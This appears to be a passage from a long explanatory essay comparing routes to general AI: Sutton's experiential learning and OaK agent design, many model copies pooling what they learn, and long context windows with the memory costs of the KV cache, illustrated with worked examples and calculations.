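- Its rewards will come from consequences. A person who rates a cake recipe by reading it can reward only recipes that already look good, whereas someone who eats the cake can report a surprise.
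- It will plan with a model of the world that it keeps correcting, and may find ways of reasoning that do not resemble human language.

A user would still choose the goal. If she asked for help getting fitter, a neural network might combine her resting heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and gradually adjust the combination based on how satisfied she was.

Silver and Sutton's position here is closer to Patel's than Sutton's interviews suggest. They say that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a powerful enough foundation, and they want to keep the breadth that human data provided. Much of their case is compatible with frozen models. A laboratory can let a model gather experience from a proof checker for months, then freeze it and sell it. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already works this way. Only the long stream of experience requires an agent that keeps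 adapting in use.

### The OaK architecture

Sutton's design for such an agent is OaK, short for Options and Knowledge. It starts with no knowledge of any particular world and acquires everything at run time. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of one of his talks from the Alberta institute where he works, lists a five-step cycle by which the agent builds its own abstractions. A delivery robot in an office could go through it like this:

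1. It constructs a new feature from signals it already has, such as "the door ahead is open".
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop. Here the option is to push the handle until the door opens.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up if it uses it.
5. It plans with these models, so that it can think "open the door, cross the corridor, call the lift" without working out each movement of the motors.

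The agent builds more abstract features from the results, and the cycle starts again. Meanwhile, it ranks its features and tracks how useful everything has been. No person chooses the skills, and this is OaK's biggest difference from the pre-baking that Patel criticises.

Every component keeps learning, and every weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. The Black and White problem shows why this could help. The best step size there was 8 when the agent looked often and 4 when it looked less often, and an agent in an unfamiliar world would have to discover such values for itself. Koop tested an algorithm that learns the step size for the problem's single weight, and it performed better than the fixed step sizes. In a large network, weights that hold stable knowledge could change slowly while others adapted quickly to the current situation.

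OaK is still a plan. Sutton said in 2025 that parts of it would be finished if deep networks could learn continually and learn how to learn. For another part, he said he had many ideas but no specific proposal. No OaK agent has shown anything like the breadth of a language model.

### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found a start-up called Oak Lab, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. They want to build an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data is ‘a big mistake’* reports that they aim to do this in five to ten years.

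The "fix" in that headline is synthetic data, which is examples generated by a model or simulator. Sutton and Javed object on big-world grounds that any simulator is also far simpler than the world. The best results in their own tradition did come from simulated games and machine-checked proofs, but those simulators were exact, unlike a simulation of a customer or patient.

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton also put language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, though The Next Web reported him as saying that language accounts for perhaps a quarter. Either way, the figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is weak evidence about AGI, because so much office work is done in language that a quarter of intelligence might cover well over a quarter of the jobs. Sutton is equally confident that catastrophic forgetting, one of the technical obstacles, is "totally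 curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a training method he helped to develop.

### Do the weights have to change?

If the big world hypothesis is true and an agent must keep adapting, then the weights θ and the saved state s, in the notation of *Continual Learning Exam*, cannot both stay fixed forever, but θ itself need not change. Silver and Sutton allow for this in a footnote, saying that an agent may adapt by any means, including in context. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Richard Sutton* made the similar point that a whole system can learn continually even if its language model does not.

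The Black and White problem illustrates this. Suppose a predictor has a frozen rule and its only context is the last colour it saw. If the twenty squares are treated as a ring and the agent looks 80% of the time, the colour has changed since the last look only about 2% of the time, so the rule can be "98% the same as last time". Its average loss is 0.10, the same as the tracking agent's. At the two lower rates of looking, the best frozen rules of this kind lose about 0.22 and 0.39, slightly less than the tracking agent. The tracking agent's weight was in effect a memory of recent colours. The experiment shows that a learner needs such a memory, but a context window could provide it equally well.

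The Go result has a similar limitation. The tracking player discarded its weights after every game, so the result is evidence of adapting within a session but not of lasting learning. Silver later built a player that combined long-term weights, learned beforehand from 100,000 games, with short-term weights learned during play. Against the weakest setting of the program GnuGo, it won 5% of games with the long-term weights alone, 18% with the short-term weights alone and 32% with both. The combination looks rather like a pretrained model with a context window.

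Sutton's side can fairly reply that someone had to know the last colour mattered to write the frozen rule, whereas the tracking agent exploited the pattern without anyone pointing it out. In Go, a short note would not have been enough, because the player with the largest patterns was adjusting up to 178,518 weights to suit one game. Defenders of language models can answer that a model learns in pretraining to work out for itself which parts of its context matter. But it does so with the concepts that pretraining gave it. If a job calls for truly new concepts, an agent that can construct features, as OaK is supposed to, would have an advantage that extra context does not provide.

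In June 2026 Sutton also made the stronger claim that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. The Millennium Prize solution that changed Patel's mind a few months later is strong evidence against this. Sutton could still say that a proof checker or a mathematician evaluated the output. That would defend his claim about models on their own, but not about models with tools, which are what people use.

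### How big is an office?

The hypothesis covers "many" decision problems, not all, and text-based work may be one of the smaller worlds. If our bookkeeper has 1,000 suppliers and each needs a 100-token note, the notes total 100,000 tokens, a twentieth of what Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold. A fixed model will be wrong about some things in the world, but those errors matter only if they affect her accounts.

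Proponents of this tradition can reply that text captures only a small part of a large world. Tax rules change, suppliers adopt new software, and other companies' agents adapt to hers. Rafiee and Sutton make the general point that to an agent much smaller than the world, the world appears to be always changing. In bookkeeping, many of these changes arrive in writing, and a note can record them. The reply is stronger for Patel's video editor, since no one announces in writing that an audience has grown tired of a certain kind of opening.

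Developers also replace their models every few months, which is a slow kind of tracking. Whether it is fast enough depends on how quickly the relevant part of the world changes, just as the agent's losses in the Black and White problem depended on how often it looked. Retraining can easily keep up with a yearly change in tax law, but not with a project that changes direction every week.

The same small problem shows a difficulty for agents that pool what they learn. Suppose one copy has settled in the black region with a weight of 2.5 and another in the white region with a weight of −2.5. Both predict well, but if they average their weights, each ends up with a weight of 0 and predicts 50%, the same prediction that tracking had improved on.

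## The case for many copies that pool what they learn

Averaging the two copies' weights ruined both predictors. It would have been better to share the fact that colours come in long runs, which is true in both regions. Whether pooling helps therefore depends on what the copies exchange and how.

Writers who expect a lot from pooling have at least three arrangements in mind: a central model that absorbs what its copies learn, independent agents that exchange knowledge as equals, and specialists that divide the work and may learn nothing from it. Discussions often fail to distinguish between these, although an argument for one can count against another.

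### One model that learns every job

Patel's idea of a model that learns from all its users' work goes back to his essay on continual learning for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), where he argues that such a model might soon become a superintelligence without further improvement in its algorithms. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". The gains would come from ordinary work, whereas in the more familiar kind of intelligence explosion they come from AIs writing the code for smarter successors.

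*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a possible mechanism that Millidge suggested to Patel in conversation. Agents do jobs, and a "hive mind" model distils what they have all learned in batches. Each agent could be quite specialised, with a shared "cognitive core" and the knowledge its own job requires. Distillation could avoid the problem with averaging, because the central model would learn to answer like the bookkeeping agents on invoices and like the legal agents on contracts.

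The Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, which Patel developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, applies the idea to a company. A central AI, called "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, keeps sending out specialised copies and reabsorbing their experience through written summaries, the models' internal representations and direct edits to the weights. Patel expects the copies to differ more in skills than in facts, because facts take up so little room that a plumbing model could easily keep its knowledge of physics. He also draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that a society's inventiveness depends on how freely information flows among its members. A firm with millions of copies would have a huge population and almost perfect communication. Patel gave himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about all this.

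The essay on firms assumes copies that are already AGIs, so it describes what might follow AGI, not how to reach it. The "intelligence explosion" argument similarly assumes agents that learn on the job as people do. If a single copy could learn any job that well, most people would call it an AGI before it had pooled anything. Pooling can be part of the route to AGI only if it helps copies that are still poor learners.

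An essay from Pathways AI on the economics of agent swarms describes hypothetical models whose weights change every night for each user, team or organisation. Reinforcement learning often needs a lot of data, so one user's day of work might produce disappointing gains, but data from thousands of users who need the same skill might be enough. Cursor already trains Composer on data from many users, though only for one kind of work.

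*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* makes the most sweeping case for a single mind. It criticises economists who imagine AGIs as separate specialists that trade with one another. The essay argues that people need prices, contracts and institutions because they cannot merge their minds, whereas AIs could, so "why would they remain separate enough to need trade?" Its main evidence is that leading laboratories' large general models outperform specialised models at nearly everything.

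Several readers doubted that merging would be so easy. One pointed out that copies that update their weights separately may no longer be compatible, and the only way to pass on a skill may be to clone the whole agent that has it. A skill held in a long context may depend on other things in that context, and the receiving copy's context window eventually fills up. The essay's author replied that a summary is usually enough. Most people become competent at a job within six months to three years, and much of what they learn in that time is general professional knowledge that the AI would already have.

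That reply is plausible for facts about clients and colleagues, but it doesn't address the tacit skills that Patel thinks no summary can convey. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel concedes that merging many users' separately changed weights into the main model may be harder than updating one user's weights, although he expects the laboratories to succeed. If such efficient learning takes a lot of computation, as Greenblatt noted in his comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, the step to superintelligence might not be quick.

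### Agents that exchange knowledge as equals

Every agent in a hive mind has to be able to reach its centre. This is difficult for a rover on Mars, because a message to Earth and back takes between 6 and 40 minutes. Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues propose a network without a centre in *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (2024). They call the idea shared experience lifelong learning (ShELL). Each agent learns throughout its working life, from its own experience and from knowledge other agents send it. The purpose is to improve each agent's own performance, and agents may have different goals.

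The term comes from *Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL)* (2021), a notice from DARPA, the US military's research agency, inviting research on agents that keep learning and share their experiences. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others’ Experiences* (2021), the agency wanted projects to start with many identical agents, send them into different conditions and reward each for its own tasks. DARPA offered up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study and $700,000 for a year's work on a proof of concept. Applicants had to work out what the agents should share or ignore, when and how to share it, and where the computing power would come from. Vanderbilt University (2021) announced one $1 million award, to a team led by Soheil Kolouri and Hamed Pirsiavash, who later co-wrote the paper with Soltoggio.

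The paper sets three objectives for such a collective:

- to learn many tasks faster than individual agents can;
- to keep adapting and adding knowledge, both over each agent's lifetime and across the population;
- to hold varied information and strategies in independent agents, so that the collective is more robust.

To achieve them, an agent must combine what it learns itself with what it receives from others, and use both to learn new tasks faster. It must also be able to request or send a specific piece of knowledge. The agents must organise their learning and communication without a central authority.

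Suppose one delivery robot has learned to open a heavy fire door. When another robot encounters one, it requests help from the network and receives the skill. It then adapts the skill to its own building without forgetting how to use the lift. If the first robot is destroyed, the second still has the skill.

Federated learning, an older and more widely used method, also trains on many devices, but in most versions it produces one model for one task. Each phone, for example, trains on its owner's data and sends only the resulting weight changes to a central server, which combines them. The main aims are to protect privacy and send less data. In ShELL, each agent has its own model and learns several tasks in succession. It can send data, parts of its network or symbolic descriptions directly to other agents whenever they need them.

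Soltoggio and colleagues suggest two ways to measure the benefit: how much better n agents perform than one after a given time, and how much sooner they reach a given level. If P₁(t) is one agent's performance across all tasks at time t, Pₙ(t) is the average performance of n agents that share, and T₁(p) and Tₙ(p) are the times they take to reach level p, then

performance advantage = Pₙ(t) / P₁(t)

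speed advantage = T₁(p) / Tₙ(p)

Suppose there are ten tasks and an agent needs a month to learn each. Ten agents each learn a different task and share what they learned at the end of the month. Each can then do ten tasks, while an agent working alone can do one, so the performance advantage is 10. It falls to 2 after five months and to 1 after ten, when the lone agent has learned every task. The speed advantage for learning all ten tasks is still 10, because the group took one month and the lone agent took ten. Soltoggio and colleagues also expect the performance advantage to shrink over time if no new tasks appear.

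Ten agents that shared nothing would on average do no better than one, so the performance measure isolates the effect of sharing. But in this example the lone agent gains the same abilities nine months later, so pooling only saved time. Pooling would do more if skills reinforced one another, so that an agent that received nine of them learned the tenth in a week. A speed advantage greater than n would be good evidence of that. An advantage of n or less could still be very valuable to a business, but it would not show that generality depends on pooling.

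### A division of labour

The other two arrangements need agents that learn, but a team of specialists could be useful even if none of its members kept learning. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists coordination among specialised agents as one of four candidate pathways from AGI to superintelligence, separate from building larger models. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) present it as a way to reach AGI itself. They argue mathematically that a single "monolithic" model is at a disadvantage when it has to do many different tasks.

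Suppose there are K tasks, and task k makes up a share αₖ of the work. Let Lₖ(θ) be the loss on that task of a model with weights θ. A specialist can use the weights θₖ that are best for its own task, while a single model has to find one setting θ that does well on average. If the loss rises like the sides of a bowl around each task's best setting, the single model's average loss is roughly

Σ αₖLₖ(θₖ) + ½ Σ αₖHₖ(θ − θₖ)²

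This equation is for a model with only one weight, and Hₖ measures how steeply the loss for task k rises around its best setting. The first sum is the loss the specialists would have. The second is the extra loss from using one compromise setting for every task, which is always positive if the tasks have different best settings. Liao and colleagues call it the "Average Trap".

A model that reads dates on invoices might have a single weight, θ, which works best at 1 for suppliers who write the day first and at −1 for suppliers who write the month first. The losses are (θ − 1)² and (θ + 1)², and each kind of supplier sends half the invoices. The best compromise is 0, with a loss of 1 on both kinds, whereas two specialist models would have no loss. If mistakes on day-first invoices are weighted nine times as heavily, the best compromise moves to 0.8, and the loss on month-first invoices rises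 to 3.24.

The obvious remedy is to show the model who sent each invoice. A network with enough weights can then treat the two kinds of invoice differently, and a single setting of the weights may be best for both. The trap is therefore a serious problem for a small model but not necessarily for a very large one. Liao and colleagues argue that the penalty remains as long as different tasks pull the weights in conflicting directions, and that it grows as the tasks become more varied. They may be right, but they do not measure the size of the penalty in any real model.

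The next part of their argument concerns data. They compare one model with a team of K specialists and a router that sends each input to the right one. Let N be the number of training examples, D the number of independent ways in which inputs can vary across all tasks, and d the corresponding number for the hardest single task. Leaving out constant factors, the errors are

single model: N^(−1/D)

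specialists: K × (N/K)^(−1/d)

With ten specialists, D = 20 and d = 4, a hundred million examples give an error of about 0.40 for the single model and 0.18 for the team. A trillion examples give 0.25 and 0.018. With only 10,000 examples, the team's error is 1.78 and the single model's is 0.63, because each specialist gets just 1,000 examples.

Both errors fall as a power of N, although Liao and colleagues describe the team's advantage as exponential. Only the number of examples that the single model needs for a given error grows exponentially with D. In the abstract they supplied for the conference website, they claim only that agentic AI offers "superior generalization and efficiency".

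The full result depends on several assumptions:

- The tasks separate cleanly and have little in common.
- Each task has one best setting of the weights, with a bowl-shaped loss around it.
- The router almost never chooses the wrong specialist.
- There is plenty of data for every task.

Liao and colleagues relax some of these assumptions. When tasks partly overlap, the loss from compromise shrinks in proportion to the overlap, and the team's advantage disappears when they overlap completely. The router also makes more mistakes as the number of specialists grows, so beyond some optimal number, adding another makes the team worse.

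The comparison is also biased against the single model. Liao and colleagues assume that real data occupy a few small regions of the space of possible inputs, which is why the specialists learn so fast. But in their formula, the single model has to learn the whole space, including the parts where no data occur. One large network could discover the same regions. Many large models already use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model's own router passes each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Liao and colleagues cite the success of this design in support of their theory, but it is equally good evidence that a laboratory can get the benefits of specialisation inside one model.

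They reply that separate agents can do more than such parts, because they can use tools, reason over many steps and pass work along a chain or a branching network. But errors can build up along the way. If each agent in a chain of ten increases the error it receives by half, the final error is about 58 times the original, whereas if each agent halves the error, almost none remains. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend placing critics and checkers after long chains and before important decisions. They attribute the frequent failures of today's agent teams to poor design of this kind. This explanation is reasonable but hard to refute, because people can judge a design good or bad after seeing whether the team succeeded. Testing it requires experiments that set the design in advance.

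If the Average Trap is as serious as the paper suggests, it counts against the hive mind, because a central model that absorbs every job has to compromise between them. But the trap can't be weakening general models much if they beat specialists at almost everything, as *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* maintains. Some proposals fall between a single general model and separate specialists. Millidge's hive mind keeps its working agents specialised. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, by Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, proposes "continual compositionality", which means combining and recombining models and agents over time.

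### What the millionth copy adds

The benefit of pooling is easiest to see with lessons that are rare but not local. Suppose that a useful lesson comes up in one job in 100,000 and that a worker does 1,000 jobs a year. The chance that at least one of n workers meets it within a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^(1,000 × n)

If a case is so rare that a person would have to work for a hundred years, on average, to meet it once, one worker has about a 1% chance of meeting it in a given year. For 1,000 copies that pool what they learn, the chance that at least one meets it is about 99.995%, so each copy soon has experience that no human career could provide. This is the most solid part of the pooling claim. But a thousand more copies could raise the chance by only 0.005 percentage points, so almost everything they could add would be lessons from rarer cases.

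| How often the lesson comes up | Chance for one worker in a year | Chance for 1,000 pooled copies | Chance for 1,000,000 pooled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 job in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 job in 100,000 | 1% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| 1 job in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 job in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

Rare lessons are also worth less unless the stakes are high. For a worker who does 1,000 jobs a year, a lesson that saves $1,000 each time it applies is worth $10 a year if it applies in one job in 100,000, but only a tenth of a cent if it applies in one in a billion.

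Patel expects diminishing returns for this reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he writes that the first 1,000 consulting agents will each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth will see anything very important that the other 999,999 missed. He wouldn't be surprised if improvement followed a power law in the number of copies. If 100 times as many copies found ten times as many lessons, for instance, a million copies would find about 32 times as many as 1,000 would.

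The calculation assumes that one encounter is enough to learn from. A model that needs 1,000 examples would not learn much from a pool of 1,000 copies, which meets the case only about ten times a year. Collecting 1,000 examples in a year would take 100,000 copies. Diminishing returns therefore set in later for models that need many examples, and today's models have more to gain from very large numbers of copies than human-like learners would. Extra copies don't help with purely local lessons, such as those about our bookkeeper's supplier, because only one copy deals with that supplier.

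Lessons also go out of date. If tax law changes and a new kind of problem starts to appear in one job in 100,000, a pool of 1,000 copies will meet it after about five weeks on average. A million copies working around the clock will meet it in less than an hour. A very large pool would therefore learn about such changes sooner, even in an occupation where it knew hardly more than a smaller pool.

Patel has drawn different conclusions about what this means for competition. In December 2025 he did not expect the first laboratory with continual learning to gain a decisive lead, because he thought the early version would be weak and other laboratories would soon copy and improve it. He accepted that if a complete solution appeared suddenly, it would be "game set match", in the words of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. He also noted that earlier advantages people had expected to be self-reinforcing,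 such as user engagement and synthetic data, had done little to reduce competition.

By August 2026 he was predicting in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that the returns to being ahead "will accelerate". The best model would attract more users and harder work, and so learn more. Laboratories would release their best models sooner, because they would lose a month of experience for every month they kept a model private. They might subsidise customers who let the model train on their sessions. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because changing models would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months getting to know the company.

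The arithmetic supports his earlier view when competitors do the same kind of work. If a leader has a million copies in an occupation and a rival has 100,000, both are almost certain to encounter a one-in-10-million lesson within a year. The leader has a clear advantage only with lessons so rare that they seldom matter. For a one-in-a-billion lesson, the leader's chance is 63% and the rival's is 9.5%. The later view is more convincing if the leader's customers bring it kinds of work that the rival never sees. What a customer loses by leaving is a separate matter, because it depends on what the model has learned about that customer. That loss could protect a laboratory's income even if its copies never pooled anything.

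These figures don't depend on where the copies store the lesson. A thousand frozen copies sharing one library of notes would have the same 99.995% chance of encountering it, and they would benefit just as much if a written note could convey the lesson.

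## The case that larger models with longer contexts are enough

AGI may require only a frozen model that can read a good enough record of past work. Amodei defended this view in a February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks that two things developers already know how to improve "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can use the same software as office workers.

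### Breadth and a long context

The first is the breadth of a model's training. A pretrained model already knows more than Amodei does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, and reinforcement learning adds practical skills. The model therefore starts with much of the general knowledge that a new employee has to pick up at work. The second is in-context learning, which Amodei compares to human learning on the job, though he calls it "a little weaker and a little short term". He would need days or weeks to read a million words, so a model that takes in a million tokens can learn a good deal about one workplace within a session.

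Patel again asked why companies train skills into models in advance if models will soon learn as they work. Amodei answered that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a much wider range of web pages and could continue patterns it had never seen. For example, given a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would do a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to start generalising in the same way as training spreads from mathematics contests to code and many other tasks. The analogy with pretraining does not establish how well practice on work from many offices would prepare a model for the peculiarities of a particular office.

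Amodei accepts that models need far more examples than people do and calls this a "genuine puzzle", though he guesses that it doesn't matter. A human brain has a lot of useful structure at birth, while a model's weights start out random. He therefore places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the number of examples needed in training is not a strong objection, because the relevant comparison is between how a trained model learns from its context and how an adult learns at work.

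### The codebase and the video editor

Amodei's best example is programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that users of Claude Code seldom complained that the model lacked a year's experience at their company. A new programmer may need six months to understand a large codebase, while the model reads the code into its context window and starts work.

Patel objected that programmers have an "external scaffold of memory" in the codebase, and that he did not know how many other jobs have one. Amodei replied that this supports his case, because if the model can read the code and get everything a person would have learned on the job, it has done that learning in context.

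The reply counters the claim about weights for jobs that have a complete record, but it does not show how many jobs have one, which was Patel's point. Even a codebase may not explain why programmers rejected an earlier design. Patel also mentioned a study from the previous year in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt more productive with AI, although their output fell by about 20%. Amodei answered that the benefit within Anthropic was unmistakable, and estimated that coding models were speeding up overall progress by 15–20%, compared with 5% six months earlier. Neither the study's result nor Amodei's estimate isolates the value of familiarity with the code.

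Before an AI could work as Patel's video editor, somebody would have to assemble the record. Amodei suggested that an AI could go through the earlier interviews, the edit history and the reactions on Twitter, and then question Patel and his staff. He thought the main obstacle was that models were still unreliable at operating a computer. Scores on OSWorld, which tests that ability, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a little over a year. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists 89.3% for that model and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on part of a newer version of the test. Patel nevertheless said in November that GPT-6 could not be his video editor, so computer use was probably not the only obstacle. The other obstacle could be an inability to learn on the job, or something simpler, such as a poor eye for video.

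Patel's ratings of the models on a related task provide some evidence for each side. In June 2025 he gave them five out of ten for his text-based production work. By February 2026 he thought they might deserve seven for choosing clips from a transcript. They had improved without learning anything from him, as Amodei would expect. But he still could not coach a model from seven to nine the way he would coach an employee.

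Patel asked when he would be as happy with an AI that had worked with him for six months as with a human editor who had done the same. Amodei guessed one to three years, or early 2027 to early 2029. He called this a hunch with about even odds and put the chance within ten years at 95% or more. His forecast relied on more than long contexts, since he also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

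### Lambert's systems problem

Lambert, who answered Patel's original essay in 2025, thinks the difficulty lies in the software around the model. Hardly anyone has given a model all the relevant context of a job. An office worker's emails, drafts, meetings and results are scattered across many programs, and the tools of 2025 did not gather them into a form a model could use. Everything Lambert had published in his newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, according to an estimate by GPT-5 Pro, and some models could already take in that much at once. He expected that an agent with all those posts, labelled by topic and performance, could give him useful advice about the next one. Patel's results may have been disappointing partly because he gave the models one passage or transcript at a time.

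Lambert also rejects the idea that AI must learn as people do. Engineers built airliners without copying how birds fly. He thinks language models already reason, though not as people do. He expects them to learn continually in their own way too, through longer contexts, better retrieval and several models working together. He predicted better context management in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027.

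Lambert is right that the method does not matter if the work is equally good. But Patel's complaint is also about the quality of the work, because his editors are better in their sixth month than in their first. If Lambert's explanation is right, an agent with the full archive would improve in a similar way as the archive grew. The two also disagree about what counts as AGI. Lambert regarded the systems of 2025 as already a form of AGI and did not think AGI had to be a drop-in replacement for a human worker, whereas Patel requires it to do whole jobs.

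### Prosaic continual learning

A 2026 proposal called "prosaic continual learning" describes how ordinary engineering could supply the memory without new theory. When an agent finishes a task, it writes short memories, such as "this supplier writes the day first", which go into the context window of every later session. It also writes detailed documentation of what it did and found, stored in files that later copies open only when they need them.

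Agents already do this, but often badly. To write a useful memory, a model has to work out what it knows from the session that a fresh copy would not know, and then predict how that copy will react to the note. Some models also bring up remembered facts where they have no relevance. The proposal would train both skills by reinforcement learning. One copy does a task and writes its notes. Fresh copies then attempt further tasks with those notes, and the reward is

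reward = average score on all the tasks − λ × length of the memories

where λ sets the price of each extra token. Most of the later tasks, perhaps 89%, would resemble the first. About 10% would be unrelated, so that the model learns when to ignore its notes, and 1% would be the same task again. A copy that had learned about our bookkeeper's supplier might be followed by one that matches more of her invoices and another that writes a poem, for which the date format is useless.

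This training would change the weights in the laboratory, but afterwards the agent could learn about a new workplace with its weights frozen. The method is still a sketch without experimental results. It also needs tasks that a program or person can score quickly, so it would be easier to apply to processing invoices than to a year of video editing.

Suppose an agent has a context window of a million tokens and each task needs 500,000, which leaves 500,000 for notes from earlier tasks. If the agent does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes for each, it will fill the space in 50 days. If it limits its new notes to 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space will last 500 days. In either case, the developer will probably have released a better model before then, which can take over the notes and shorten them.

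### How long a job fits in the window

An alternative is to skip the summaries and keep everything. If a job generates 30,000 tokens of text a day, then a window of 15 million tokens can hold

15,000,000 / 30,000 = 500 days

or about two years of work. At roughly three words for every four tokens, 30,000 tokens is 22,500 words, which is two and a half hours of speech at 150 words a minute. That seems a reasonable allowance for what a person in an office reads and hears that is worth keeping. Six months, or about 125 working days, would take 3.75 million tokens.

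The result depends heavily on how many tokens the agent uses each day. An agent that does ten tasks a day at 500,000 tokens each uses 5 million tokens a day, which would fill a 15-million-token window in three days. Video also takes up far more room than text. So an agent with a window that size would still need notes in many jobs, though it could write longer ones and discard less.

### What the memory costs

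A language model does not reread its whole context from scratch for each new token. As it processes a token, most of its layers store two sets of numbers: keys, which later tokens use to judge whether this one is relevant, and values, which contain the information they take from it. Engineers call this store the KV cache. Consider a model with 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. Each token takes

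2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

where the first 2 counts keys and values separately. This is about 0.33 megabytes, which matches Patel's figure for Llama 3 70B, and 15 million tokens take about 4.9 terabytes. That model's weights take only 0.14 terabytes.

Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 processors, has about 14 terabytes of fast memory, so one worker's history would occupy more than a third of it. Copies can share weights, but each worker has a different history, so running 2,400 workers together, the number of streams that Patel thought would use the hardware fully, would take the memory of more than 800 racks. Longer histories also require much more computation. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading 15 million tokens takes about 225 times as many comparisons as reading one million.

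Current prices give a rough idea of the expense. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input and $0.20 per million tokens reused from the cache. At those rates, 15 million tokens would cost $120 to read once and $3 to reuse at each later step. An agent that takes 200 steps a day would cost $600 a day in rereading alone, comparable to a professional's pay. No one sells a context window of that size, and the real price could be higher. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists input to that model on Amazon's cloud service at $10 per million tokens for contexts up to 272,000 tokens and $20 for longer ones.

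### Shrinking the cache

Some methods compress the cache of an existing model. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) sorts them into eviction (discarding entries that seem unimportant), merging (combining entries), and quantization (storing each number with fewer bits). Quantization is fairly safe, but its savings are limited. Tests in *AnchorKV* (2026) found that a cache with 3.5 bits per number performs close to the original, but going from 16 bits to 3.5 shrinks the cache by less than a factor of five. Eviction can save more memory, but it is risky for an agent that is supposed to remember a job, because a remark that seems trivial may matter months later.

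Developers can save much more memory if they design the model for a small cache from the start. Many recent models are hybrids in which only some layers keep the full history. *HeadWiseKV* (2026) points out that those few layers can still determine whether a long request fits in memory, and proposes giving each attention head only as much history as it needs.

Among the makers of widely used models, the Chinese company DeepSeek has gone furthest in shrinking the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three ways to do this: reduce the size of each entry, the number of entries (by combining several tokens into one) or the number of layers that keep their own cache. Storing numbers at lower precision is a fourth. The savings multiply, so if the 80-layer model combined every four tokens into one, shared one cache among every four layers and used 4 bits per number instead of 16, its cache would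 shrink by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, from 4.9 terabytes to 77 gigabytes.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a million tokens, the model's cache is about 2% as large as that of a conventional model with 8 heads of size 128 at 16 bits. The model's successor, V4.1-Flash, needs 890 bytes per token for its long-range memory, 1/437 as much as DeepSeek's first model.

| Design | Stored data per token | 15 million tokens |
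|---|---|---|
| The 80-layer model at 16 bits | 327,680 bytes | 4.9 terabytes |
| The same model at 3.5 bits | 71,680 bytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| The same model with the 2% ratio of *DeepSeek-V4* | about 6,600 bytes | about 100 gigabytes |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 890 bytes | about 13 gigabytes |

The figures in the last two rows hold only if the savings continue at 15 million tokens, and both DeepSeek models support only a million. Even so, a 13-gigabyte cache would fit on a single processor, so memory need not be the obstacle it appeared to be.

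V4.1-Flash also avoids most of the computation. An indexer scores the stored entries, and each long-range layer reads only the 512 that seem most relevant to the current token, plus the most recent text. As a result, extending the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. This should work well for the bookkeeper's agent, which needs to find one remark about dates. It is less clear that it would work for an editor's sense of what an audience enjoys, which may depend on a slight tendency across thousands of reactions. The model can look up different entries for each token it writes, so it may still gather such evidence over a long chain of reasoning, but only if its searches target the right entries.

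### Longer windows in the laboratory and on sale

When Patel said that users notice models getting worse as their contexts grow, Amodei called longer contexts "an engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. He suggested that quality falls when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. The remedy is to train on longer contexts and provide enough memory to serve them. Patel wondered whether training on longer contexts would leave fewer training examples for the same amount of computation, but they did not pursue the point.

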